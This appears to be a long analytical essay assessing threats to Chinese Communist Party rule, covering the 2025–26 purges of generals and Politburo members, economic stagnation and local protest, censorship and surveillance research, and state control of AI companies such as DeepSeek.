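Bo Xilai was the party secretary of Chongqing, a Politburo member and the son of a revolutionary leader. In 2011 he was campaigning almost openly for a seat on the Standing Committee. That November his wife, Gu Kailai, murdered a British businessman, Neil Heywood. Bo fell out with his police chief, Wang Lijun, who fled to the American consulate in Chengdu in February 2012 and told officials there about the murder. Bo lost his Chongqing post in March and his Politburo seat in April, and in 2013 a court gave him a life sentence for corruption and abuse of power.

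Bo had a possible ally in Zhou Yongkang, the Standing Committee member in charge of the police. Ajirotutu and colleagues argue that Bo became a competitor to Xi partly because he and Zhou used the security services for political ends. But the rest of the leadership stayed united. The party held its congress in November 2012, and Xi took over as planned and later moved against Zhou.

Bo controlled the police in one city but had no army, and the Standing Committee was not split over policy as it had been in 1989. His rivals could present him as a criminal, which spared them a public argument about his politics. Outsiders would have known much less if Wang had not fled to foreign diplomats. Other struggles may have been contained without becoming public.

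If Bo's case counts as contained, the party has had one open split in the fifty years since the arrest of the Gang of Four. That would be a rate of about 2% a year, or roughly a 10% chance within five years. This estimate is only a starting point, because a single case is consistent with annual rates from a small fraction of 1% to about 11%.

### The purges of 2025 and 2026

The Central Military Commission chosen in 2022 consisted of Xi and six generals. Five of the six have gone:

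- Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his seat in 2023.
- Miao Hua, who ran political work and therefore promotions, lost his in June 2025.
- He Weidong, a vice-chairman, vanished from public view in March 2025, and the party expelled him that October.
- Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, came under investigation in January 2026.

Zhang's fall was the most surprising. He was the country's top general, a veteran of the war with Vietnam and the son of a comrade of Xi's father. In January, the army's newspaper accused him and Liu of undermining the chairman's authority over the commission. On 21 September, Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reported the formal findings that the two had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for promotions. Military prosecutors now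 have the case. Xi left for a summit in the United States shortly afterwards, which he probably would not have done if he feared his own army.

The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its October plenum. NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026) reports that 33 senior party members were expelled and that 279 of the 376 full and alternate members named in 2022 attended, so more than a quarter were missing. The official communique, published by Xinhua, lists 162 full members, compared with the 205 elected in 2022, and 117 alternates, who have no vote. Many of the absentees are probably under investigation, though some may have been ill or dead. *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式* (黃, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, puts attendance a year earlier at 315. It cites a Hong Kong outlet's finding that this year's attendance rate was the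 lowest since 1978.

ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remain on the military commission. Zhang, the only officer left, has made his career in discipline and investigates other officers.

On 24 November, the authorities announced the case against Chen Jining, the Shanghai party chief. Chen joined three other fallen Politburo members: He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui, a former party secretary of Xinjiang. The next day, according to the news site AsiaOne, Shanghai's remaining leaders pledged their loyalty to Beijing. Leaders in that position have no other choice, so the pledge is weak evidence of what they think, but it is consistent with the absence of any visible attempt to protect Chen.

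Nobody outside the leadership knows why Chen Jining fell. Tatlow and Feng (2026) suggest in *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* that he had lost his protector. He belonged to a network from Tsinghua University whose senior figure, Chen Xi, a former head of the party's personnel department, retired in the summer. Xi Jinping also studied at Tsinghua and had promoted Chen Jining.

The timing has precedents. Bishop (2026) points out in *Another Politburo member goes down* that the last Shanghai party chief to come under investigation was Chen Liangyu in September 2006, a year before a congress. Few people considered Hu Jintao, the General Secretary at the time, all-powerful. A Politburo member also fell in the months before the congresses of 2012 and 2017. One fall before a congress is therefore fairly normal, but four in one term is unusual, and Mingda Qiu of the consultancy Eurasia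 Group calls the pattern unprecedented in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026).

### Officials who run technology and weapons

The purges have reached people important to advanced technology, mostly in the military and industry. Jin Zhuanglong, a former minister of industry and information technology, was among the 33 people whose expulsion the plenum confirmed. The ministry carries out much of China's industrial policy on chips and AI. His predecessor, Xiao Yaqing, was purged in the summer of 2022, when investigators also detained Ding Wenwu, who ran the main state fund for the chip industry.

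The purges have also reached weapons makers. In December 2023 China's top political advisory body removed three executives from state companies that build rockets, missiles and arms. Ajirotutu and colleagues count at least 45 officials purged from the army and parts of the defence industry between 2023 and July 2025. Of these, they classify 17 as operational commanders, 9 as political commissars and 8 as logistics or procurement officers, which leaves 11 in other jobs. They find the number of commanders odd, because commanders have fewer chances to take bribes than people who buy equipment or decide promotions. This is some evidence that Xi had motives beyond fighting corruption.

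The evidence on scientists is weaker. Ma Xingrui ran China's main space contractor before entering politics, and Chen Jining is an environmental engineer and a former president of Tsinghua. Both had left research years earlier. Tatlow and Feng cite a Chinese political scientist, Mao Shoulong, who wondered whether Chen was too much of an expert for his own good, but this is speculation about one man. None of the officials named here ran an AI laboratory.

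The purges' larger effect may be on the officials who remain. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told NPR that closer inspection could make local officials play safe and experiment less, the opposite of what Xi wants. Developing chips and data centres requires officials who will approve large, risky projects, and an official whose last two ministers were purged might reasonably be reluctant to approve anything alone.

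### Coups that did not happen

Rumours that Xi or the party is about to fall have a poor record. In March 2012, days after Bo's dismissal, stories of gunfire and military vehicles in central Beijing spread online, and the authorities closed 16 websites and detained six people over them. In September 2022, a claim that generals had put Xi under house arrest spread worldwide while he was out of public view after a trip to Central Asia. He appeared at an exhibition a few days later and won his third term the next month.

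The rumours of 2025 were more elaborate. One claimed that four retired leaders had forced Xi to agree to resign. Ajirotutu and colleagues checked what they could and found most of the claims provably false. Xi's appearances in the main party newspaper had not declined, contrary to some rumours, and he was still chairing meetings and receiving foreign leaders. Ajirotutu and colleagues suggest that the stories persist partly because many in the elite miss the years before Xi and because an anonymous rumour is a low-risk way to test whether others are unhappy too.

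Rumours about less senior people have been more accurate. He Weidong and Li Shangfu both disappeared weeks or months before the government admitted that anything was wrong, and the speculation about them was correct. Some rumours were still wrong. In October 2026 Hu Chunhua, once a possible successor, missed a ceremony where he had a reserved seat, prompting rumours that he was in trouble. According to 黃, he then appeared at the plenum's closing session. Bishop writes that in November Yuan Jiajun, the party chief of Chongqing, was rumoured to be next, but Chen fell instead.

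An unexplained absence is worth noting, but a story about a plot against Xi is very weak evidence unless there is also such an absence. A quiet month in Beijing is not good evidence that nothing is happening, since Khrushchev's removal and the arrest of the Gang of Four both surprised outsiders.

### Strength, or trouble stored up

The party says the purges have made it safer. Zhang Fuhai, a senior discipline official, said after the plenum that the leadership had "eliminated serious hidden dangers", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). Many foreign analysts agree at least that Xi is in control. He has removed the top general, dozens of other commanders and four Politburo members, and no one has publicly resisted. The boldest recent call for him to step down came from a businessman in Tokyo with no power in China, in a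 letter that Tatlow and Feng describe.

The opposing view is that a leader who keeps having to purge people he promoted has lost either his judgement or his control. Ajirotutu and colleagues, writing before Zhang Youxia's fall, laid out three possibilities that are still useful. Xi might be fully in charge, with officials competing beneath him. He might be diminished, still in office but facing rival centres of power in the army, the provinces or large industries. Or he might be finished, either removed or reduced to a figurehead. They judged the first most likely and the last least likely, but thought a slide into the second could no longer be ruled out.

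Their signs of a diminished Xi include long vacancies, unusual turnover and contradictory signals from different party bodies. China now has many long vacancies and a lot of unusual turnover, but a strong leader who purges people faster than he can vet replacements would produce both as well. Contradictory signals would be stronger evidence, and there was a hint of them in late 2024, when the army's newspaper ran articles praising collective leadership. By January 2026 the same newspaper was denouncing Zhang for undermining the chairman, so whatever the earlier articles meant, any backers they had seem to have lost.

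The purges also lower the chance of success an official would need before joining a coup. The official who needs an 80% chance was assumed to be safe if he stayed loyal. If he has a chance *q* of falling anyway, he needs only a 0.8 × (1 − *q*) chance of success. About one in six Politburo members has fallen since 2025, which would lower the threshold to 67%. Five of the commission's six generals have fallen since 2023, which would have lowered it to 13% for them. Yet there is no public evidence that any of the five attempted a coup. Each may have thought he would be spared, but more likely Xi's surveillance of the army left them with almost no chance of success. That explanation is the best argument that Xi is as strong as he looks.

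It doesn't follow that the system is sound. Shih's account of Mao suggests that a leader can be very safe and still leave behind people who can't hold power or trust each other. For the 2027 congress, this gives three forecasts:

| Reading | What to expect in 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Xi can remove anyone | He keeps all three top posts and refills the military commission with officers who depend on him | A rival with his own following enters the Standing Committee |
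| Xi is already losing control | The congress is late, or key seats stay empty or go to other networks | A punctual congress and a full commission of Xi's choosing |
| Xi is strong now but his system is fragile | The same as if he can remove anyone | Very little until he goes, and then a quick agreement on a successor |

More purges would not show which of these readings is right, since all of them allow for more. A smooth congress would not show that the system is sound either, because a fragile system under a strong leader would also produce one. IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026) reports a view that those absent from the October plenum have probably lost their seats for good, which would leave Xi with an unusually large number to fill. Torigian told NPR that the turnover makes it unclear whom Xi will find to fill them.

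Appointments to the military commission are the best evidence of whether Xi is in control. If he is, he should be able to appoint several new generals by the end of the congress, mostly from outside the networks of the men he purged. If the seats stay empty well into 2028, or the new vice-chairmen are figures with their own following whom Xi had previously held back, he is probably bargaining with someone. Thomas thinks the same disorder makes Xi unlikely to risk using force over Taiwan until he feels more comfortable with the party he leads.

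## Economic stagnation and unrest

A weak economy could threaten party rule even if Xi Jinping stays healthy and his colleagues stay loyal. In the usual account, growth slows, people blame the central leadership, local protests join up, repression fails or the elite divides, and the regime then changes course or falls. In late 2026, China has slower growth, frequent local protests and probably more people who think the economy is unfair, but there is little sign that the protests are joining up or that the police can't contain them.

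If each of the five steps had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 3% (0.5⁵). Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a scenario that goes straight from a recession to a revolution skips several points at which such a sequence usually stops.

### The economy in late 2026

China's economy is still growing. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) puts growth in the first nine months of the year at 4.6%. Growth slowed from 5.0% in the first quarter to 4.3% in the second, then rose to 4.5% in the third. The government's target for the year is around 4.5 to 5% (Li, *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026*, 2026).

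The average hides a wide gap between factories, which are doing well, and construction, which is shrinking fast. These official figures for January to September come from 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026):

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Exports | +16.4% |
| High-tech manufacturing | +14.3% |
| Disposable income per person, after inflation | +4.4% |
| Retail sales of consumer goods | +1.1% |
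| Fixed investment | −7.2% |
| Sales of new buildings, by floor area | −13.2% |
| Property investment | −20.6% |

Some economists think China's official growth figures are too high. Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, estimated that the economy grew by 2.4 to 2.8% in 2024, about half the official 5%. Even at that rate, the economy would still have been growing, though slowly.

Local governments are in worse financial shape. They used to raise much of their money by selling land to developers, but these sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. The finance ministry put their hidden debts at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, and a year later Beijing announced a 10-trillion-yuan plan to replace most of them with cheaper official bonds. The International Monetary Fund's estimates are higher, at around 60 trillion yuan, because they include all borrowing by the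 companies that local governments set up to fund projects. The bond plan gives local governments more time to repay, but a county with little land to sell still has less money for its contractors, teachers and police.

Most people in mid-career still have jobs, but young people do much worse. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) gives an urban unemployment rate of 5.1% for October, and 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59. Haberler's *Çin'de 16-24 yaş grubunda genç işsizlik oranı eylülde yüzde 18'e geriledi* (2026) puts unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, at 18.9% in August and 18.0% in September. The August figure was a record, according to *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026), but this series only begins in December 2023. An older series that included students passed 21% earlier in 2023.

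These statistics don't show how many jobs AI has eliminated. Zhaopeng Xing, a bank economist quoted in *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026), blames both AI and weak demand for the pressure on jobs. A record 12.7 million students were also due to graduate this year. Youth unemployment was already 18.9% in August 2025, so a year of rapid progress in AI has not visibly raised it. AI may still have had a small effect, or it may have lowered the pay and quality of first jobs without changing how many people have one.

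### Whom people blame

In the 2000s, many observers expected China's growing inequality to end in an uprising. Martin Whyte, a Harvard sociologist, disagreed in *Myth of the Social Volcano* (2010). His surveys found that most Chinese people attributed poverty to a lack of ability, effort or schooling, and expected their own lives to improve.

Whyte, Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky analysed new surveys with the same questions in 2023, and the answers had changed a lot. Mazzocco and Kennedy, in *Is It Me or the Economic System?*, report that the share of people who agreed that effort is always rewarded fell from 62% in 2004 to 28%. The share who thought lack of ability was an important cause of poverty fell from well over 60% in 2014 to 31% in 2023. Unequal opportunity rose from fifth to first among the causes people gave, and an unfair economic structure from ninth to third.

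The survey method may explain part of this change. In 2004, 2009 and 2014, interviewers questioned between 2,500 and 3,300 people in person. The 2023 surveys, with 7,500 to 13,000 respondents each, ran online through the payment app Alipay, according to the South China Morning Post. The researchers weighted the answers by province, age, gender and education, but people may be franker with an app than with an interviewer. The 2023 surveys also came soon after the lockdowns of 2022, when many families had lost income. Still, the method probably can't fully explain differences of 30 percentage points.

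Chinese people have long rated the central government above the local officials they deal with, so someone who blames "the system" for poverty doesn't necessarily blame the Politburo. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), a Harvard study that Anthony Saich co-wrote, found that 93% of respondents were satisfied with the central government in 2016 and 70% with their township government. A national slump can therefore make people very angry at county officials while they still hope that Beijing will step in.

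People report such high approval partly out of fear. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick gave people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Half the respondents' lists included an extra statement about supporting the party. The difference between the two groups' average answers shows what share of people agree with that statement, without anyone having to reveal their own opinion. Support was over 90% when researchers asked directly, but between 50 and 70% by this method.

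People also seem less gloomy about their own finances than about fairness. In a survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 43% expected to be better off in a year and 8% expected to be worse off. Whyte and his colleagues don't expect major instability. Mazzocco and Kennedy think protest is so risky that discontented people are more likely to put less effort into their work, avoid attention or emigrate than to challenge the party.

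### Many protests, few connections

Protest is common in China. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, collects reports of protests from the news, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Its *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* (2026) counts 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024.

The counts for 2026 are lower, but censorship may explain the drop. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) lists 846 events between April and June, 45% fewer than a year earlier. In February, the internet regulator told platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the monitor therefore missed half of all protests, the true figure would be about 1,700, up from roughly 1,540 a year earlier. This correction is crude, since one protest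 can produce many posts and the monitor has other sources, but it is large enough that the counts can't establish whether protest is rising or falling.

The causes of the protests are clearer. Citing the monitor's latest issue, 吳 (2026) reports in *中國「異見」遍地開花* that workers led 44% of protests from July to September, homeowners 27% and rural residents 9%. More than half of the workers' protests were at building sites, mostly over unpaid wages. Protests against land seizures and demolition rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Homeowners used to complain mainly about developers who hadn't finished their flats, but over half of their protests now concern the companies that manage their buildings. Shopkeepers and small suppliers, who want lower rents or overdue payments, protested more in the first half of 2026 than in any other half-year on record.

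Most of these complaints stem from the property slump, so there is good evidence that a weak economy produces protest. But the protesters target a particular employer, developer, management company or local government. A district government can often end a wage protest by finding the money or arresting the organisers, and workers at a site in the next province have no reason to join in. The protests are also small. In Freedom House's first four months of data, reported by The Washington Times (2022), 60% had 10 to 99 participants and about 7% had 100 to 999.

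Bigger crowds tend to gather after a personal tragedy. Freedom House has found about 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a child, a disabled person or, once, animals brought hundreds of people onto the streets. Heavy-handed policing can make a local protest grow within hours. In August 2025, police in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, broke up a protest over the bullying of a teenage girl. Thousands came out that evening, and some chanted for democracy. In Chongqing in June 2026, the first arrests at a protest over the killing of cats and dogs also drew more people, and crowds kept returning for four days until the police cleared them. None of these protests became a national movement. On the first evening of the Chongqing protest, hundreds of people marched over a boy's drowning in another district 300 kilometres away, but Freedom House reports no link between the two crowds.

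Protesters could unite more easily if they had an organisation. In Poland in 1980, strikes over meat prices led workers to form a committee across many factories and then a trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. China allows no similar organisation. The closest equivalent may be the owners' committees that residents of a housing estate can legally elect, but local authorities often obstruct even those. A regime can still survive for years after such an organisation forms. The Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, and the communists held power until 1989.

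### The protests of November 2022

Protests spread across China in November 2022 after a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people on the 24th. Many Chinese people believed Covid barriers had trapped the victims. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and elsewhere, many holding blank sheets of paper. CNN verified 23 demonstrations in 17 cities. In Shanghai, some people shouted for Xi and the party to step down.

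Zero-Covid made this possible because it gave people in every city the same grievance, against a policy Xi had publicly claimed as his own. Police then went to the likely meeting places in large numbers, checked phones and detained participants, and the demonstrations ended within days. On 7 December, the government dropped most of its Covid controls.

The protests probably sped up a change that was already under way. The government had eased some rules on 11 November, before the fire. Daily cases had since reached a record of around 40,000, more than local officials could trace, and testing was draining their budgets. Xi didn't present the protesters as a threat to the regime when he met Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, on 1 December. According to European officials, he told Michel they were mainly frustrated students.

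In this case, repression worked and no split in the leadership became visible, but the government still changed the policy. A government can concede as soon as protests spread, even while its police can still contain them. The evidence supports a scenario in which Beijing suddenly reverses an unpopular policy much more strongly than one in which protests bring down the government, as they do in *AI 2027*.

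If AI caused mass unemployment, the protests might look more like those against Covid lockdowns in 2022 than like the usual disputes over wages. Graduates in every city would lose the same kinds of jobs at about the same time, to a technology that the central government openly promotes. The government would also find job losses harder to resolve than lockdowns, which it could end with an announcement, because it would have to replace perhaps ten million office jobs. This is speculation, since no country has yet had such a shock.

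### Censors and cameras

For protests to spread, people need to know that others are protesting and where. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that censors concentrate on removing this information. They used software to download millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could delete them, and later checked which had disappeared. They then compared how much censors deleted during sudden surges in discussion of a topic and at other times.

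Deletions rose sharply when a topic could bring people onto the streets, as after the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011. Lantern's summary of the results gives an average increase of 27 percentage points for topics with potential for collective action, and slight decreases for government policy (1 point) and other news (4 points). Censors removed about 80% of posts on topics that could lead to a gathering, whether the posts attacked the state or supported it. Harsh criticism alone did not make a post more likely to be deleted.

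Later researchers have questioned how tolerant the censors are. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' explanation with the older view that the party bans whatever threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky argue in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) that some of the criticism survived because officials had asked for public comments on those subjects. The 2026 order against "negative feelings" is also much broader than a ban on calls to gather. But the censors still watch protests closely. Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protests in the second half of 2025 and found that two-thirds were gone.

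The police have also bought technology to monitor the streets. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial-recognition AI helps local governments control unrest. According to ScienceBlog, their data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and places that had bought more of it had less unrest later.

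Places that buy cameras may differ from others in many ways, so the second finding needed a better test. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but doesn't depend on police equipment. Fair weather increased unrest in places with little police AI and had a smaller effect in places with more. This is good evidence that the technology suppresses ordinary local protest, but weaker evidence about a national crisis, when cameras might identify far more people than the police could arrest.

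Surveillance may also change how officials treat the public. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that Chinese counties with digital surveillance arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Officials who can identify organisers have less need to win over everyone else with public goods. Protest would then become rarer even as more people had a reason to protest, so a country with few protests might be less stable than it looked. Local governments are still buying such tools. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) describes how the group Tibet Watch studied police tenders and found fleets of drones across Tibet, especially in areas prone to protest.

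This system's weak point is the people who give the orders. In 1989 the protests grew while the leaders disagreed about how to respond, and better cameras wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. All the evidence on censorship and surveillance comes from years when local officials and the central leadership wanted the same thing.

### Whether slumps bring down ruling parties

Economic crises sometimes bring down dictatorships, but those run by a party survive them better than most. Geddes, Wright and Frantz argue that a party with branches across the country helps a regime survive a crisis by directing scarce money and jobs to the people most likely to cause trouble. The following cases aren't a representative sample, but they show how much some party regimes have survived.

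| Country and period | The economy | The regime |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | Famine killed tens of millions | The party stayed in power and retreated from its most damaging policies |
| Vietnam, mid-1980s | Inflation reached hundreds of per cent | The party began market reforms in 1986 and still rules |
| Cuba, 1989–93 | Output fell by about a third | The party still rules |
| Mexico, 1982–2000 | A debt crisis, then a decade of almost no growth in income per person | The ruling party lost the presidency in 2000, after growth had returned |
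| Malaysia, 1997–98 | Output fell by 7% in 1998 | The ruling coalition held power until 2018 |
| Indonesia, 1997–98 | Output fell by 13% in 1998 | President Suharto resigned in May 1998, and free elections followed |

Cuba's regime survived a far worse slump than the one in which Indonesia's Suharto fell, so the size of a slump doesn't explain which regimes fall. In *Economic Crises and the Breakdown of Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), Thomas Pepinsky, a political scientist at Cornell, compares Indonesia with Malaysia, which faced the same financial panic. The Malaysian government's main supporters, Malay businesses and Malay workers, could all accept controls on moving money abroad, which let the government cut interest rates and spend. Suharto's supporters were split between business owners who could move their wealth overseas and opposed such controls, and those with fixed assets at home,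 who needed the cheap credit that controls would have allowed. Suharto wavered between the two groups and lost the support of both.

If Pepinsky is right, the most dangerous economic question for the party is who pays for the bad debts. Beijing could make the central budget, the state banks, the provinces or ordinary savers pay, and all but the savers have representatives inside the party. China already controls the movement of money abroad and owes most of its debt to domestic lenders, so it has more time to spread the losses than Indonesia had, and a long dispute over them is more likely than a panic.

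### Stagnation before and after 1985

The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a communist regime that stagnated and then fell, but it fell about fifteen years after the stagnation began. By American estimates, the economy grew about 2% a year from the mid-1970s to 1985. Russia had no mass movement against the party during those years. Living standards were still rising slowly, oil exports paid for imported grain, and the KGB kept the few dissidents isolated. The leadership also took care not to provoke workers. In 1962, soldiers had shot dead more than twenty people in Novocherkassk during a protest over food prices, and afterwards the state kept basic food cheap at growing cost.

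In the Soviet Union, stagnation mattered mainly because it persuaded some leaders that they had to change the system. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985, loosened censorship and in 1989 allowed partly competitive elections. In July 1989, hundreds of thousands of coal miners went on strike, at first over soap, food and pay. Unlike workers under Brezhnev, they could read about one another in the newspapers and form committees without going to prison. By then, low oil prices and large deficits had left the government short of money, and the republics were beginning to demand independence. The economy shrank badly only in 1990 and 1991, when the party was already losing control.

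The five-step story therefore has the order wrong for the Soviet case. The leaders changed course first, which allowed the protests to join up and then divided the elite. Xi knows this history and has built much of his rule around not repeating it, so a stagnating China under Xi would most likely tighten control. A successor might not, particularly if ten years of slow growth had discredited Xi's policies. A scenario that ends in 2028 leaves too little time for any of this to happen. One that runs to 2040 should consider stagnation and succession together, because a new leader who inherits a failing economy is more likely than Xi to try a risky reform.

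## Party control of China's AI companies

Even if its leaders are united and the public is quiet, the party has to get what it wants from the companies that build China's AI. Most scenarios assume that it can. The record since 2020 suggests that the party can stop a Chinese company from doing almost anything, including selling itself to foreigners. It has had less success in getting companies to do something difficult, such as training good models on Chinese chips, and by December 2026 there was no sign that it had merged them into a national project. It is therefore safer for a scenario to assume that China will block the sale of an AI company than that it will pool its computing power.

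### How the party steers a private company

The party constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members. According to official figures, 73% of private companies had one in 2017. The organisation takes part in major business decisions at state-owned companies, but has a narrower formal role at private ones, where it promotes party policy, oversees compliance with the law and leads the trade union. Its secretary at a private company is often one of the company's managers. The party can use the organisation to gather information and pass on instructions, but does not get a vote on what the company builds.

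A small shareholding can give the Chinese state a vote on a company's board. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of the ByteDance subsidiary that holds the Chinese licences for Douyin, along with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. An ordinary owner of 1% would not have that right. Investors call such stakes "golden shares". They mostly concern what appears on news and video platforms, so they are weak evidence that the state directs a company's AI research.

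Licensing gives the party more control over AI itself. Since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies are expected to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of these questions must be acceptable, and it must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. But the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so a laboratory could build a very powerful system and use it for its own research without needing this licence.

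The state also funds much of the industry. *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how government money has reshaped start-up funding. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan recently began investing, but the official who announced this in October did not name the companies or the amounts, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026). One known recipient is Kling, Kuaishou's video-generation unit, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026).

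The state also supports AI companies through computing power. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the system "managed pluralism", in which the state plans the power stations, data centres, chips and training of engineers, and the companies that use these resources compete with one another. Since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres towards western provinces with cheap land and electricity. Procurement rules and tax breaks guarantee some demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Officials also informally advise state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia, the American company that makes the leading AI chips. The government can tighten or drop this advice without publishing anything, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how firmly officials apply it.

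Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Chinese authorities had been restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies since the start of the year. They have now begun telling some executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children also need permission to travel abroad. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026) adds that the restrictions cover even short private trips.

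The Party's harshest means of control is to discipline founders and financiers. Investigators can question them, stop them from leaving the country or detain them, often without explanation. Bao Fan, a banker behind many of China's biggest technology deals, disappeared in February 2023. His company announced ten days later that he was cooperating with an investigation.

### Ant and the crackdown of 2020–22

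On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, gave a speech accusing financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ant, the payments and lending company he controlled, was about to sell shares worth around $34 billion, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and Ant's managers, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

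Ma wanted to list Ant as a technology company, subject to light regulation. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept about 2% of them on its own books, so banks bore most of the risk. Regulators wanted Ant to hold capital against its lending, as a bank would. Ant restructured to meet their demands, and Ma gave up control in January 2023.

The government also acted against other companies. Alibaba paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan in 2021. The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York that June, although the Cyberspace Administration had urged it to wait. Within days the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and a year later the company left the exchange. In July 2021 the government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out most of the industry.

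No company successfully resisted the campaign, but Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. The party found that it needed the industry's confidence. In April 2022, with the economy weak, the Politburo promised to support internet companies again, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs.

### DeepSeek, a champion the state did not choose

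Another guest at that meeting was Liang Wenfeng, whose company, DeepSeek, had just surprised the world with a cheap model that could compete with American ones. In 2017 the science ministry had named its first AI "national champions", companies that the state favours and steers as the leading firms in a strategic industry. They included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a hedge fund that Liang ran in Hangzhou, and officials seem to have paid it little attention until it succeeded.

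The authorities then moved quickly to protect DeepSeek. According to news reports in March 2025, some of its staff had handed in their passports, and a provincial government was screening investors before they could meet the company's managers. The authorities wanted to keep the company's knowledge in China, while researchers presumably wanted to attend conferences and keep their options open. The authorities prevailed, and the travel limits of 2026 extended the same approach to other companies.

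They did less well on chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, but the training failed repeatedly, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. It switched back because Huawei's chips weren't good enough, not because it was defying the party.

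In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. It raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Li (2026) in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang kept control of the company by leading the round himself and told investors he was still pursuing AGI.

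State-backed investors bought stakes in DeepSeek a few months later. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* found some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors in the October round. Registration records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) list two state telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, alongside private investors such as Tencent. The two rounds raised roughly 160 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the size of the national AI fund. A company that can raise this much has some choice of partners. DeepSeek hasn't published the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the state investors received special rights.

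Official favour hasn't exempted DeepSeek from scrutiny. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that the Cyberspace Administration was checking whether DeepSeek and another leading developer, Moonshot AI, had passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. If they did, they were sending Chinese users' data to an American competitor without the regulator's approval.

### Who decides which chips to buy

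Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips because the chips are fast and the companies' engineers already know the software. The party wants the companies to stop depending on a supply that Washington can cut off, and wants Huawei and its domestic rivals to have customers. Until late 2025, American export controls were the main obstacle to getting the best chips. Then President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, in return for 25% of the revenue. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect the money as a tariff.

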